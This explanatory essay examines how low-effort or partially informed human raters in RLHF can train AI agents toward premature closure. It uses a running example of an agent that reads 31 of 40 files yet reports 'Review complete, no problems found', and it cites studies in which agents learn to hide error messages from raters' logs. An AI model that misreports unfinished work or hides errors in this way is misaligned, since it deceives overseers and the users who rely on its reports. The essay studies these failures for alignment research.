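# Low-effort raters and premature closure in AI training

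## How ratings become a training signal and what low effort means

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, train them partly on people's judgments of their outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the first model until its outputs score well. The raters may be paid annotators or ordinary chatbot users. They can take the time to check whether an output's claims are true, or they can judge it by how it looks. If enough raters judge by looks, training may reward answers that look finished over answers that the model verified before reporting. This hypothesis has partial support, and models that stop early and claim success may do so for other reasons.

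Suppose a company asks an AI agent to review 40 files of code. On one run, the agent reads 31 of them, stops, and writes report A: "Review complete, no problems found." On another run, it reads all 40 and writes report B, which names one test it could not run. Report A is tidier, but it is an overclaim, a statement that contradicts the agent's own record of its actions. The log shows that the agent never opened nine of the files. Report B is less tidy because it discloses a real gap in the review.

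### From a click to a changed model

The rater sees the request and the two reports, and picks one. The interface varies. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows an early Anthropic interface in which annotators talked with a model and chose between two answers, a ChatGPT screen that showed an ordinary user two completions side by side, and the thumbs up or down that many products use. Some companies also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but they usually reduce the rating to a binary choice before training.

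If the rater picks A, the company gets a preference pair consisting of the request, a chosen output (A) and a rejected output (B). The pair doesn't record whether the rater opened the log or spent four seconds on the job. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both answers may be bad.

Developers then use a large collection of such pairs to train a reward model. The common recipe, which Lambert sets out in full, starts from a language model and adds a small layer that turns a request and an output into a single number, the score *r*. A formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, links scores to choices:

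$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is *e* raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to the power of each score. The right-hand form gives the same number using the logistic function σ, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two.

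Training runs this formula backwards. The developers already know the choices and want the scores that make those choices most likely, so they minimise the quantity

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model starts out with B one point ahead of A, this loss is 1.31 on the pair in question; with A one point ahead it is 0.31. Each training step therefore nudges A's score up and B's down, and the nudge is largest where the reward model had the order the other way round. If 70 of 100 raters preferred A, the best-fitting lead would be the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points. The arithmetic is the same whether those 70 people read the log or read the word "complete".

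A reward model has to score outputs that no rater ever saw, so it must rely on features that chosen outputs tend to share. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the book, lists what the single score reflects: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each output has an underlying strength and that choices reflect it with noise. Lambert's *Lecture 2* calls this "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

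The last step changes the agent. Developers train it to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the agent in training, *x* a request and *y* an output. The first term is the average score that the reward model, r<sub>θ</sub>, gives to the agent's outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and the developers set its weight, β. In practice the agent works through fresh requests, the reward model scores each result, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of result more frequent. No rater looks at any of these. A simpler variant has the model write several answers, keeps the one with the top score and trains on that, and it depends on the scores just as much.

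So if the reward model scores reports like A above reports like B, the agent will drift towards writing reports like A. It might change only its wording, admitting less often that tests would not run. It might also do less of the work, because handling the last nine files adds nothing to its reward if the reward model is given only the final report.

Human ratings are only part of the training signal for current models. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can build pairs without a rater. For many other tasks, an automated grader, often an AI model, replaces the rater. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems.

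RLHF also relies on an intuition, stated by Lambert, that judging is far easier than generating. This is fair for a short poem but only partly true for report A. A rater who has the log can quickly see that the agent opened 31 files, but to find out whether the nine unread files contain a bug, the rater has to review them.

### Satisficing, from Simon to Krosnick

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how people decide when comparing every option would take too much effort. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described a chooser who has to search for options and starts with an aspiration, a rough idea of how good an option ought to be. The chooser stops searching at the first option that meets it, which Simon called satisficing. Classical theory had assumed a chooser who knows every option and can compute every consequence.

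Simon did not mean satisficing as a criticism. The economist George Stigler had proposed that people search until one more look costs as much as it is worth. Simon objected that this requires them to estimate the costs and returns of further search when the situation is already too complex for them. A rater has the same problem, since it is hard to know how useful another ten minutes with the log will be before spending them. People's aspirations also rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce, so a rater who has spent the morning on bad reports might settle for less in the afternoon.

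Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to surveys, where respondents face a long series of demanding questions for little apparent reward. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, developed it into a general theory, and Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, restated the theory at length. A careful respondent goes through four steps, each with a counterpart in rating: interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, integrate it into a judgment, and translate the judgment into one of the available answers.

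| Step | A careful rater with reports A and B | A rater who satisfices weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Takes "Which is better?" to mean which review the agent did properly | Takes it to mean which report reads better |
| Gather information | Opens the log, counts the files, looks into the missing test | Skims the two reports |
| Form a judgment | Weighs a false "complete" against an honest gap | Weighs "no problems found" against "could not run" |
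| Choose a response | Marks B | Marks whichever seems better so far |

Krosnick describes weak satisficing as going through all four steps with less diligence at each, and strong satisficing as skipping the middle two. A strong satisficer looks for a hint in the question's wording that suggests an answer that is easy to pick and defend, and answers arbitrarily if there is none. Krosnick treats careful answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum.

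For raters, it makes sense to call satisficing weak if the content of the reports affects the choice at all, and strong if it doesn't. Someone who picks A because it contains the word "complete" is judging by an easy cue, which is weak satisficing even if it took two seconds. Always clicking the left-hand report or tossing a coin is strong satisficing. Other shortcuts on Krosnick's list of survey behaviors also apply to raters. Survey respondents may take the first reasonable answer in a list, much as a rater can find A acceptable and barely read B. They may agree with whatever the question asserts, as a rater does who believes "Review complete" without checking. They may also choose a safe midpoint, which for a rater means marking the pair as a tie.

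The analogy is imperfect because a survey respondent searches their own memory, while a rater has to search logs, files and outside sources. The second step can therefore take a hundred times as much effort as it does in an opinion poll. But careless rating is easier to detect than careless survey answers, because a rater's evidence includes facts that can be checked, such as how many files the agent opened, while an opinion has no correct answer.

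In Krosnick's theory, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult and when their ability or motivation is low. A task is harder when the question is obscure, the relevant information is hard to retrieve, the pace is fast or there are distractions. Reviewing forty files of unfamiliar code would be difficult by this standard. Ability is greater in people who are good at complex mental operations and practised at thinking about the subject, so a working programmer will get through the log faster than someone who has never seen one. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to the person, whether they think their answers have useful consequences, and how tired they are. An annotator late in a shift who never hears what happens to the ratings has little motivation, and the same is probably true of a chatbot user who wanted one answer and was asked to compare two.

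### Premature closure

Satisficing by raters might encourage a behaviour in the model that medicine calls premature closure. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave three case abstracts to physicians, residents and medical students, asked for complete, precise lists of the patients' problems, and found that premature closure was frequent. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) covers 100 cases of diagnostic error, 33 of them fatal, and defines premature closure as a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. It was the most common cause of error, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so they are not a random sample of medical mistakes. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning,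 describes premature closure as treating a working diagnosis as final and not pursuing further tests.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, applied the term "premature closure" to language models and defined it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". In one test, they deleted the correct option from half of a set of medical exam questions, allowed the models to abstain, and counted every answer to an altered question as premature closure. On one exam set, five models each answered between 55% and 81% of the altered questions. The term extends naturally to agents with tasks, where it means committing to a conclusion, or declaring a task finished, before the evidence or the work supports it.

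Report A fits on both counts, and its conclusion is risky because "none found" supports "none there" only if the search covered everything. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests this inference with pairs of questions, one with complete evidence and one with partial evidence. With plain prompts, all three models were more likely to conclude "none" from an incomplete record than to hold back when the record was complete. They often gave the same confident negative to both questions in a pair.

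Premature closure is a different fault from being wrong. The nine unread files may well be clean, in which case "no problems found" is true, but the agent still had no grounds for writing it. An agent that reads all 40 files, runs every test and misses a subtle bug is wrong but did not close early. Bi, Wang and Ma (*Not Until the Evidence Says So*, 2026) measured the two faults separately, using cases from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects, where "cause undetermined" can be the correct result. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a frontier model, named the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it.

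In one case, a small aircraft hit trees after failing to climb on the third take-off attempt. A test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but the examiner ran it without oversight, and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini identified the power loss and wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but closed the case anyway.

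Length is also a poor guide to quality, so Report B could be the better report even if it were a single line. Handler and colleagues describe a patient who reports recurrent hand tremors with almost no context. Grok 3 answered prematurely, giving a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice before it recommended follow-up care. When the prompt urged caution, the same model gave a less elaborate answer that touched briefly on possible causes, put an examination by a clinician first, and said when to seek emergency care. Its score against the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

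Confidence can also be appropriate. After 40 files and a full set of working tests, "no problems found" is what the agent ought to write, and a string of caveats would make the report worse. Confidence is earned when it depends on the evidence, and Bi and colleagues tested whether it does. They removed the items that supported a conclusion and, in a control version, the same number of other items. A model whose confidence follows the evidence should close far less often when the supporting items are removed. Gemini's rate of closing fell by only 7 percentage points relative to the control. For a much smaller model trained on examples of well-judged investigations, the rate fell by 26 points.

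### Trying and failing

A company gives a rater three minutes to compare the pair of reports. She starts checking the list of files against the log and has reached the twelfth file when time runs out. Nothing so far contradicts report A, so she picks it. A colleague with the same three minutes glances at both reports and picks A after five seconds without opening the log. The company gets two identical preference pairs, which have the same effect on the reward model's training.

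Only the colleague made a low effort. Low effort means that the rater could have checked with more work but did not. Inability means that no amount of effort would have been enough, because the time was too short, the subject was beyond the rater or the screen did not show the log. Krosnick's theory does not fully separate the two. In it, difficulty and low ability are causes of satisficing because they make a careful answer take more effort. Past a certain point, though, they make a careful answer impossible, and willing and unwilling raters end up making the same guess.

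Survey data give some reason to take inability seriously. Krosnick and Alwin used a 1980 national survey in which people rated how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Nearly 10% of respondents gave all 13 the same rating. The researchers expected this to be less common among better-educated people and among parents, who should care more about the subject. Better-educated people did vary their ratings more, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Being a parent made no significant difference. Taken at face value, these results suggest that skill mattered more than interest. But parenthood is a crude measure of motivation, and a person who gives every quality the top rating may mean it. Krosnick and Alwin conceded that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether a given respondent was satisficing.

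An experiment with raters can better separate lack of effort from lack of time, by changing one thing at a time. If the colleague starts to pick B when paid for accuracy but still given only three minutes, the problem was effort. If the first rater picks B when given half an hour, the problem was time. Many real cases will involve both, since a rater who sees that three minutes isn't enough may never open the log.

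## When low effort favours finished-looking answers and when it only adds noise

A company that collects thousands of comparisons will get some from raters who never opened the log. How much harm these raters do depends on how they choose. If they click at random, they only shrink the better report's lead, but if they tend to pick whichever report looks finished, the worse report can win.

### One pair of reports, two ways of choosing

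If one of the nine files the agent skipped in the earlier example contained a bug, Report A's "no problems found" would be false. Report B would list the bug and still include a note that one test could not be run.

Many raters compare the two. A share *v* of them check, and those who check pick B with probability *a*. The rest go by appearance and pick A, the tidier report, with probability *b*. The chance that a rater picks B is then

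$$P(B) = v\,a + (1-v)(1-b)$$

The first term covers raters who check and choose correctly, and the second covers raters who don't check but happen to pick B anyway. If appearance favours A (*b* above 0.5), B wins more than half of the comparisons only when

$$v > \frac{b - 0.5}{a + b - 1}$$

Suppose that raters who check pick B 95% of the time, and raters who judge by appearance pick A, the false report, 70% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since only experiments can measure how strongly people favour tidy, confident text. B then wins most comparisons only if more than 31% of raters check (0.2 divided by 0.65). If only 10% check, A wins 63.5% of comparisons. The threshold is 18% if appearance-led raters pick A 60% of the time, and 47% if they pick it 90% of the time.

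In Bradley-Terry scores, B's 36.5% share puts report A ahead by 0.55 points. If everyone had checked, B would lead by 2.94.

Training can magnify even a half-point lead in score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that at the theoretical end point of training, a score lead of Δ multiplies the odds of the favoured output by *e* to the power Δ/β, where β is the penalty weight. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.55 multiplies the odds by about 250. An agent that began by writing the two kinds of report equally often would end up writing reports like A more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this end point, and how closely depends on the model and the training procedure.

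Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether differences in reward scores predict changes in behaviour for a different fault, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The model of reports A and B depends on this link between scores and behaviour, although the experiment did not involve unfinished work.

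### Noise and bias

If 10% of raters check and the rest click at random instead of judging by appearance, B wins 54.5% of comparisons and leads by 0.18 points. The signal is much weaker than it would be with careful raters, but it still favours the better answer.

| Share who check | B's share if the rest go by appearance | Score gap | B's share if the rest click at random | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
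| 0% | 30% | A leads by 0.85 | 50% | None |
| 10% | 36.5% | A leads by 0.55 | 54.5% | B leads by 0.18 |
| 31% | 50% | None | 64% | B leads by 0.57 |
| 50% | 62.5% | B leads by 0.51 | 72.5% | B leads by 0.97 |
| 100% | 95% | B leads by 2.94 | 95% | B leads by 2.94 |

In Krosnick's terms, random clicking is strong satisficing and judging by appearance is weak satisficing. So the rater who does less work can do less damage. Most workforces probably contain both. If *w* is the share of raters who go by appearance, and everyone who neither checks nor goes by appearance clicks at random, then

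$$P(B) - \tfrac{1}{2} = v\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - w\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The share of raters who click at random drops out of the right-hand side. With the same figures as before, one rater who checks offsets 2.25 who go by appearance. A workforce in which 5% check, 10% go by appearance and 85% click at random therefore slightly favours B. A workforce in which 30% check and 70% go by appearance favours A, even though it has six times as many raters who check.

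Hiring more raters of the same kind helps only against random clicking. If 10% check and the rest click at random, B wins a majority of 100 comparisons about 79% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 more than 99% of the time. If the rest go by appearance, B wins a majority of 100 comparisons about once in 500 attempts and practically never wins a majority of 1,000, so the larger sample makes the company more certain of the wrong answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise says that asking people more often can overcome random error, but that the only way around systematic error is to ask different questions.

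Even random errors average out slowly if they are correlated across raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who write about raters under prolonged stress, give an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The raters' judgments are then about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation is hypothetical, and they note that nobody has measured it directly among RLHF annotators. In their model, the correlation makes estimates less precise but leaves the average bias unchanged.

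Whether each kind of satisficing adds noise or bias also depends on the task. A rater who always clicks the left-hand report adds only noise if the company shuffles the positions, but adds bias if report A tends to appear on the left. Weak satisficing can also be harmless or even useful. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* describes it as an incomplete or biased search for information, and an incomplete search adds only noise if it favours neither report. If careless raters took an admitted gap as a sign of honesty, they would favour report B and *b* would fall below 0.5.

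The reward model cannot correct for low effort, because its training data does not record which raters checked the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, which affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model. They proved that, with unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each alternative.

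With only two reports, the Borda count picks the one with more votes. A third report can change the order of the first two. Suppose B beats A in 56% of comparisons, and add report C, an untidy draft that states that the review is unfinished. If A beats C 80% of the time because it looks much better, while B beats C only 66% of the time, then A averages 62% and B averages 61%. The reward model ranks A first, although most raters who saw A and B together preferred B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other option head-to-head. So a company can have enough careful raters for the pair it is worried about and still reward the wrong report.

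### When the skipped files are clean

So far, careful raters have had an obvious reason to reject report A, because it missed a bug. But the nine skipped files will often contain no bug, and then A's "no problems found" will be true by luck. We call the probability of this *q*.

Suppose that every rater is careful but sees only results, meaning the two reports and an accurate list of the bugs in the code. When A has missed a bug, they pick B 95% of the time, as before. When both reports are right, they have nothing to hold against A, and 60% of them prefer it because it is cleaner. Report A then wins with probability

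$$P(A) = 0.6\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

which passes one half when *q* passes 82%. That is not a demanding condition. If each file independently has a 1% chance of containing a bug, nine skipped files are all clean 91% of the time, and A wins 55% of comparisons even though every rater has checked the results. If half of the raters go by appearance instead, A needs its skipped files to be clean only 45% of the time.

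Reports like A can win most of the votes and still have a lower average score. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the average score gap follows the average of the log-odds, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Here, each narrow win puts A 0.41 points ahead, while a missed bug puts it 2.94 behind. If the reward model can distinguish the two cases, for instance because B lists a bug in only one of them, reports like A score higher on average only when *q* exceeds 88%, which it still does at the 1% bug rate.

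Suppose instead that the same raters can see that agent A opened 31 files and agent B opened 40. They have a reason to prefer B even when the files A skipped were clean. If they pick B 95% of the time whether or not those files were clean, *q* no longer matters. Raters who check only the results reward an agent for being right, which is more likely with careful work but can also happen by luck. To reward verification itself, they have to see evidence of the work.

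### Raters who see only part of the run

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about raters who see only part of what an agent did. In their model, each run has a true value *G*, which a fully informed rater would give it. The actual rater sees some observations, such as a log or a final report, forms a belief about what happened, and uses that belief to calculate the run's expected value, *G*<sub>obs</sub>. The rater then chooses between runs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using *G*<sub>obs</sub> in place of *G*, while the developers train the agent as if the rater had seen everything.

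The theorem also assumes a single rater with fixed values, unlimited comparisons, and observations that are always the same for the same run. Under these assumptions, training favours the agent whose runs look best on average. The difference between looks and truth splits into two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

*E*<sup>+</sup> is how much the rater overestimates a run, and *E*<sup>−</sup> is how much the rater underestimates it. Averaged over an agent's runs, the value a run appears to have to the rater equals its true value plus *E*<sup>+</sup> minus *E*<sup>−</sup>.

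If no agent both looks best to raters and performs best, the best-looking agent looks better than the best-performing one but does worse. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than they do the best-performing agent, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation rises and makes the agent look better, and overjustification when underestimation falls but true performance falls too. The theorem guarantees at least one of the two.

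An agent that skipped nine of 40 files and wrote "Review complete" would be committing deceptive inflation. An agent that read all 40 and then spent an hour writing thirty pages to prove it would be overjustifying, if the user had better uses for that hour. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as a bound on the size of the error. If careful reviews are worth 8 points and hasty ones are worth 5, the hasty agent can score higher only if raters misjudge the difference by at least 3 points in its favour.

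Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with software installation. In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent either hid a failure or never tried to install it. When the rater isn't suspicious enough, a log that omits CUDA looks better than one with an error message, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

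But a rater can also be too suspicious. In the other example, the agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and a successful installation leaves no trace in the ordinary log. The agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read if the rater doubts that no trace means success, and it learns to skip the installation if the rater trusts the missing trace too much. The simulations matched the theory in all but four settings.

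The rater in this theorem does her best with what she can see. If she also knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, the apparent and true value of its work would agree on average. The result also applies to raters who make little effort, because a rater who never opens the log sees no more than one who can't access it. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to uncertainty about the future, such as whether the reviewed code will fail next month, which reading the log can't settle.

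The reward model's input also matters. In Lang and colleagues' setup, the model receives the whole run, while the rater has only a limited view of it. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes giving the reward model only what the rater saw, so that training doesn't treat the rater's judgments as reactions to events the rater didn't know about. This removes a mismatch in the training data, but a reward model given only two final reports still cannot identify which agent skipped files.

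### How raters choose their effort

None of this explains why 10% of raters might check rather than 60%. VanBeselaere (2004), in *The Shirking Model*, a doctoral thesis about surveys, offers an explanation borrowed from labour economics. Effort brings a respondent some benefit, such as the satisfaction of expressing an opinion, and it also has a cost. The respondent picks the level of effort *e* that maximises

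$$U(e) = B(e) - C(e)$$

where *B* is the benefit and *C* the cost. The researcher, meanwhile, needs enough effort for a reliable answer. VanBeselaere defines shirking as choosing less effort than that. The two levels can differ because the respondent bears the cost of careful answers while much of the benefit goes to others. Greater ability lowers the cost, stronger motivation raises the benefit, and a harder question raises the amount of effort that a reliable answer requires.

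A rater who earns a dollar per pair of reports makes $60 an hour if she skims each pair in one minute. Spending another two minutes counting the opened files in the log cuts this to $20. Reviewing the nine unread files might take three hours, which cuts it to about 33 cents. Unless she cares about the result or her pay depends on accuracy, the model predicts that she will skim, and even a fairly conscientious rater would stop at the log. So *v* can vary by task within the same workforce. The same people could be well above the 31% threshold when they compare short poems and well below it when they compare code reviews.

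Repeated clean results can also discourage checking. If the skipped files are usually clean, a rater who has reviewed ten sets and found nothing wrong has less reason to review the eleventh.

Krosnick proposed a formula in which the probability of satisficing equals difficulty divided by the product of ability and motivation, each with its own weight. VanBeselaere agreed that these factors matter but objected that no theory supported combining them this way. The shirking model instead derives the probability by comparing the effort a person chooses with the effort the question needs. Neither can be observed directly, so VanBeselaere had to use stand-ins such as response times.

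The shirking model also assumes that people can weigh effort against its benefits, which Simon doubted. VanBeselaere accepted this difference and avoided the word "satisficing" because she models respondents as fully rational. For raters, the assumption is most plausible when a task repeats. Someone on her five-hundredth code review knows roughly how long it takes to read the log and how often it reveals anything, while a chatbot user who sees a single comparison does not.

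### What these models leave out

The probability model divides raters into those who check and those who don't, but effort comes in degrees. A rater who opens the log and stops at the twelfth file falls in between. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their own work simplifies in a similar way, since people form beliefs about only a few features of what an agent did in a complex environment. The probability model also leaves out automated checks. A test that fails when the agent skips a file could outweigh a large error by raters.

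Shapira and colleagues show that the change in behaviour depends on how often the starting model already produces each kind of output, as well as on the score gap. If an agent almost never skips files before training, there are few reports like A to reinforce, and moderate training will change little.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that the probability model holds *a* fixed while the agent learns. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The AI Security Institute's post raises a related problem with measured error rates. People may be wrong on only a small share of ordinary questions, but trained systems can steer towards those questions, so a low error rate in a pilot study guarantees little once training begins. This would lower *a*. If raters who check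 pick B only 75% of the time, the threshold rises from 31% to 44%. If they do no better than chance, B cannot win a majority however many of them check.

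## What experiments with human raters show

The figures in the two-report model, such as the 70% of appearance-led raters who pick the tidy report, were only illustrations. Experiments with real raters can replace some of them. Very few of these experiments vary how much effort the raters make. Most change the text but not the raters' time or pay, so they show what attracts people who are rating at their usual level of effort.

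### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early attempt to vary only the text. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and most requests included a hidden instruction. One instruction asked for a reply in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", another for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive reply, and two more for simple or complex language. The raters, hired through the research website Prolific, saw only the request and the answers. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answer sounded.

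The three researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which hired raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

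The assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, yet the hired raters marked fewer than a third as many. A company that relied on those marks would have concluded that the assertive style was more accurate.

The researchers' own rates are less certain than they look in the table. Three hundred examples spread over five styles leave about 60 each, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is the difference between roughly seven answers and fifteen. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The hired raters' undercount is more certain because it appears in all five styles.

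Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues could not tell which way the influence ran, since a good answer may also strike people as assertive. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between how assertive a model's text sounded to people and how certain the model was internally, which makes tone a poor cue.

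These raters were not clicking at random. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with raters from the same website, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written to a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the one next to it more than 97% of the time. But raters can spot a summary of the wrong article from its first sentence, while they may have to search to find a false claim in a summary of the right article. Attention items of this sort therefore detect strong satisficers but miss weak ones.

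Raters also marked the mismatched answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although an off-topic statement can still be true and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Once people decide from a first impression that an answer is bad, they seem to find more wrong with it. A rater who likes the look of report A may find fewer faults in it.

The study did not vary effort or time, but the pay roughly indicates how long raters spent. Raters who marked errors got 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than two minutes and 46 seconds. In that time, the rater was supposed to read two answers, check each for seven kinds of error, and look up doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters who gave only an overall score got 30 pence a pair, which implies they spent less than 83 seconds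 on each.

One comparison came close to varying how much effort raters made. Some raters went through a list of errors before giving an overall score, and others gave the score straight away. The first group's scores more closely matched the errors they had marked. In the second group, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The list may have made people look harder, or they may simply have learned from it what to care about.

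### Doubt costs more than emphasis earns

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters were slightly less likely to choose texts with hedges, but also slightly less likely to choose texts with emphatic claims of certainty, so training on their choices might not produce boastful models. They searched the chosen and rejected texts in four public preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and for emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones.

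In paired comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. But they also chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. An open reward model trained on these datasets also penalised hedges.

This narrows the hypothesis to raters penalising visible doubt rather than rewarding emphasis. If raters rewarded emphasis, training would push models to write "I am 100% certain", which a developer could spot and filter out. If raters penalise visible doubt, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving the doubt out and writing an ordinary sentence, such as Report A's "Review complete, no problems found". The sign to look for in trained models is therefore a missing caveat, which is harder to find than an overt claim of certainty. The quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected fit this reading. Answers written under the assertive instruction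 scored only slightly above the baseline, while those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests why plain wording is enough. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was emphatic or plain. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A rater who behaved this way would open the log for report B, which mentions a gap, and accept report A without checking.

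In a follow-up, participants played 50 rounds with feedback and lost a point whenever they relied on a wrong answer. In one version, five of the first 20 replies were confident and wrong. Participants relied on such replies 73% of the time on average, and they made the right decision in 86% of the 30 well-calibrated rounds that followed. Participants who had instead seen five needlessly hedged replies recovered to 98%, so the overconfident replies did more lasting damage to participants' judgment, even though relying on them had lost points.

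The dataset results have three weaknesses. First, Zhou and colleagues did not vary anything in the preference data, and raters may be right to reject hedged answers. When nine models were asked to state their certainty on exam questions, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones only 32%, so a rater who checked everything would also reject hedges more often than not. Second, the differences are small, and one of the datasets is synthetic, according to its title. Third, and most important for reports A and B, a hedge is different from a disclosure. "One test could not be run" reports missing work without expressing doubt, and no one has counted how often raters mark down such statements.

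### Citations as a visible sign of checking

Results from 2025 and 2026 point to citations as another cue. A citation suggests that somebody has checked the claim, and a rater can verify this by opening the source. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes on answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them made an answer more likely to win the vote (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking what the sources said.

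*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers judging answers about scientific literature, by contrast, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also swayed them less than it swayed raters in *Search Arena*, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, from 102 researchers, controlling for the length and content of the answers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when it had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, and rose by 1.8 points when its sources were more varied by a similar margin. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, answers lost more often when their citations did not match their own reference list. This result shows only that the annotators read to the end, because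 a rater can spot a mismatch in seconds without opening a source.

How much appearance sways raters therefore depends on who they are and what they are rating. In the two-report model, *b* could be well above one half for chatbot users and close to it for researchers in their own field. These studies don't show what causes the difference, because the groups differed in expertise, in the questions they asked and perhaps in how much they cared, and no study varied effort or time.

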